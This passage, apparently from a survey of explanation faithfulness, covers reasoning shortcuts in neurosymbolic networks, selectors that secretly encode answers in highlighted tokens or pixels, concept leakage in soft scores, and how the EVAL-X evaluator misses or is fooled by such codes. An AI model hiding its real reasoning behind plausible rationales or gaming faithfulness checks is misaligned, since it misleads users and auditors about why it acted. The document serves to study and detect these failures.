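Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy in theory, but it can require a great many labels. Marconato and colleagues show that if the network's design imposes no limits, the number of labelled examples needed to rule out every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of combinations of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there could be about two million combinations. Labels can also be wrong. In the driving data, many scenes lacked labels for the concepts that justify a left turn, and training on them did not fix the network's concepts for that action.

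Andolfi and Giunchiglia use far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for the labelled examples of a concept becomes its prototype. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept:

```
P(concept c | image) = exp(−d_c²) / sum over all concepts k of exp(−d_k²)
```

Here d_c is the distance from the image's list to the prototype for c. Training on the rules changes the network in ways that also depend on these distances, so the labelled examples keep influencing how the network classifies unlabelled images.

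They compared prototypes with other remedies on the task with even and odd digits. One of these, an entropy term, rewards a network for using all its symbols about equally often. The scores are F1 for concepts, out of 100:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy term | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
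| All three of the above | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

With ten labeled images, prototypes did about as well as the three other remedies together, and far better for Semantic Loss. The labels alone don't explain this, because ordinary networks that first trained on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, scored only 39 to 55. On a second task, with colored shapes, this pretraining worked almost as well as prototypes, so most of the benefit there came from the labels. Prototypes also need examples of nearly every concept. DeepProbLog's score for the shapes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labeled example, and to 42 when two had none.

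Results on real driving scenes were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised the concept score from 8 to 16, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. With prototypes, the network stopped using the same few combinations of symbols for so many different scenes. Both scores are well below the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog without concept labels, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept end up close together, which is easier to achieve with single digits than with a street full of objects.

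If nobody can remove a shortcut, the system can at least express uncertainty about what its symbols mean. Suppose one network for the two-image task uses the intended map and another uses the swap. Given a 0 and a 1, both lead to "different". A system that averaged their outputs would assign probability 1 to "different" but give each image a 50% chance of being a 0 and a 50% chance of being a 1, which is exactly what the training data justify.

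A single network that treats the images as independent can't do this. If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, the probability that the digits differ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its answer becomes uncertain too. Training therefore pushes it toward one confident map. Marconato and colleagues discuss groups of networks as one way to make a system less confident in the symbols that shortcuts affect. The lower confidence warns users about those symbols and, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia note, can help developers decide which examples to have people label, but it doesn't give the symbols the right meaning.

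### Rationales that encode the answer

A highlighted word can also carry information unrelated to its meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a selector can encode the answer in what it highlights. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that picks a full stop when a review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor, which receives only that mark, learns the code and gets every answer right.

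The predictor's answer depends entirely on the rationale. Replacing the comma with a full stop would change the answer from "negative" to "positive". But the comma doesn't show what was negative about the review, because the selector classified the full text and passed on only the resulting label.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They trained a system called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel doesn't show a digit's shape, but the selector had recognized the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for it.

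When developers train the two networks together and penalize them for selecting more of the input, the networks score best if the selector first recognizes the answer and then encodes it in as few parts of the input as possible. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selector never needs more than one part if the input determines the answer and has at least as many parts as there are possible answers.

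A selector can also leave out an important input because its choice of other inputs already reveals what that input showed. In a medical example from the same paper, doctors measure troponin, a sign of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could highlight only the scan when troponin is abnormal and only the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor could then infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it received. A doctor reading the highlights wouldn't learn that troponin had affected every prediction.

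### What EVAL-X catches and what it misses

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect such codes. They train a separate evaluator to predict the correct answer from inputs with about half of the parts hidden at random. The evaluator then predicts the answer from the rationale alone. Because the parts hidden during training were random, it could not learn a private code between a selector and a predictor.

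The evaluator's accuracy on the digits was 11.4% with L2X's single pixels, about chance. The same paper introduces REAL-X, whose predictor learns from randomly hidden inputs instead of from the selector's choices. REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator, so its selected pixels contained real information about the digits. Two radiologists preferred its highlights on chest X-rays, but their preference is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

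EVAL-X would probably catch the comma, but Hsia and colleagues found codes that it misses. They ran an ordinary model on a movie review to get its answer, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. For a negative review, these might be words such as "waste" or "awful". This method uses the model's answer but no information about how the model reached it.

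With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model. Hsia and colleagues count a method as detected only if accuracy drops by more than 10%, so this method was not detected. With 100 words, the evaluator did as well as the model. When Hsia and colleagues had access to the evaluator, they could also fool it with a single word, by trying words until one produced the answer they wanted.

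EVAL-X misses these rationales because it tests whether the highlighted words predict the answer for someone who doesn't know the code, and "awful" suggests a negative review to anyone. The model might have answered "negative" because the review mentioned Iran, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, and the evaluator would still predict "negative" from "awful". The test can show that a rationale contains evidence for an answer, but not that the system used that evidence.

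Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the problem more precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, using conditional dependence. Suppose someone already knows a review contains a comma. If learning that the selector chose the comma gives them more information about the answer, the explanation encodes something beyond the words it shows.

The problem also occurs in graph neural networks that produce explanations along with their answers. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that many of these networks can be as accurate as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, and that most faithfulness measures can miss this. An attacker could create such explanations on purpose to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise in ordinary training.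 Their new measure reliably detected these explanations in both situations.

### Extra information in soft scores

Symbols can carry hidden information even when they are roughly correct. Many systems pass a score between 0 and 1 from the network to the next stage instead of a "yes" or "no". During training, the network can learn to encode information about something else in small differences in that score, which researchers call concept leakage.

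Suppose a network scores photographs for "cold", and a trained final layer answers "quiet" if the score is above 0.85. In the training photographs, people in libraries were usually quiet. The network could learn to give cold people a score of 0.9 in a library and 0.8 elsewhere. A user who saw either score would reasonably conclude that the person is cold, but the answer depends on whether the person is in a library.

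A tester can round every score to 0 or 1 and count how many answers change. In this example, the final layer would then answer "quiet" for both people, which would expose the difference. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, so a changed answer doesn't prove leakage. A tester with concept labels can also use only photographs of people who are equally cold and check whether the scores still predict who is quiet. If they do, the scores probably contain information about something besides coldness.

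Fixed rules allow less leakage than a trained final layer because they treat the score only as the probability of the named concept. The network can still raise the score for "red light" when a fallen tree blocks the road, which is the reasoning shortcut again.

### Is the explanation faithful if only the name is wrong?

When the car stops for a pedestrian and the explanation given is a red light, premises 1 and 2 both hold, because the answer came from the displayed symbol and the engine applied the rule correctly. Switching the symbol off would change "stop" to "go". One can therefore reasonably argue that the trace is faithful and only a label is wrong. Renaming the symbol "red light or pedestrian" would make the explanation accurate without changing the computation. This view helps engineers because it shows that the fault is in the network rather than the rules.

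But users see the words "red light", not an unnamed symbol, and take them as a statement about the road. An accident investigator would conclude that the car had detected a traffic light and missed the pedestrian, when the opposite was true. Such an explanation would fail Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that an explanation match the story people read into it.

The two views are about different explanations. "Symbol 2 was on, so the car stopped" is faithful, but "The light was red, so the car stopped" is not, because the computation was responding to a pedestrian. A developer can check the first explanation by looking at how the parts of the system connect. To check the second, they also need evidence about what turns symbol 2 on, such as its accuracy on labelled images that include pedestrians without red lights.

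Renaming the symbols is enough to fix a simple swap of 0 and 1, but it doesn't always make an explanation useful. If a network gives the same symbols to many different scenes, an accurate name might be a long list of unrelated situations. For the selector that uses punctuation, an accurate name for the comma would be "the selector classified the review as negative". The explanation would be true but would only repeat the answer.
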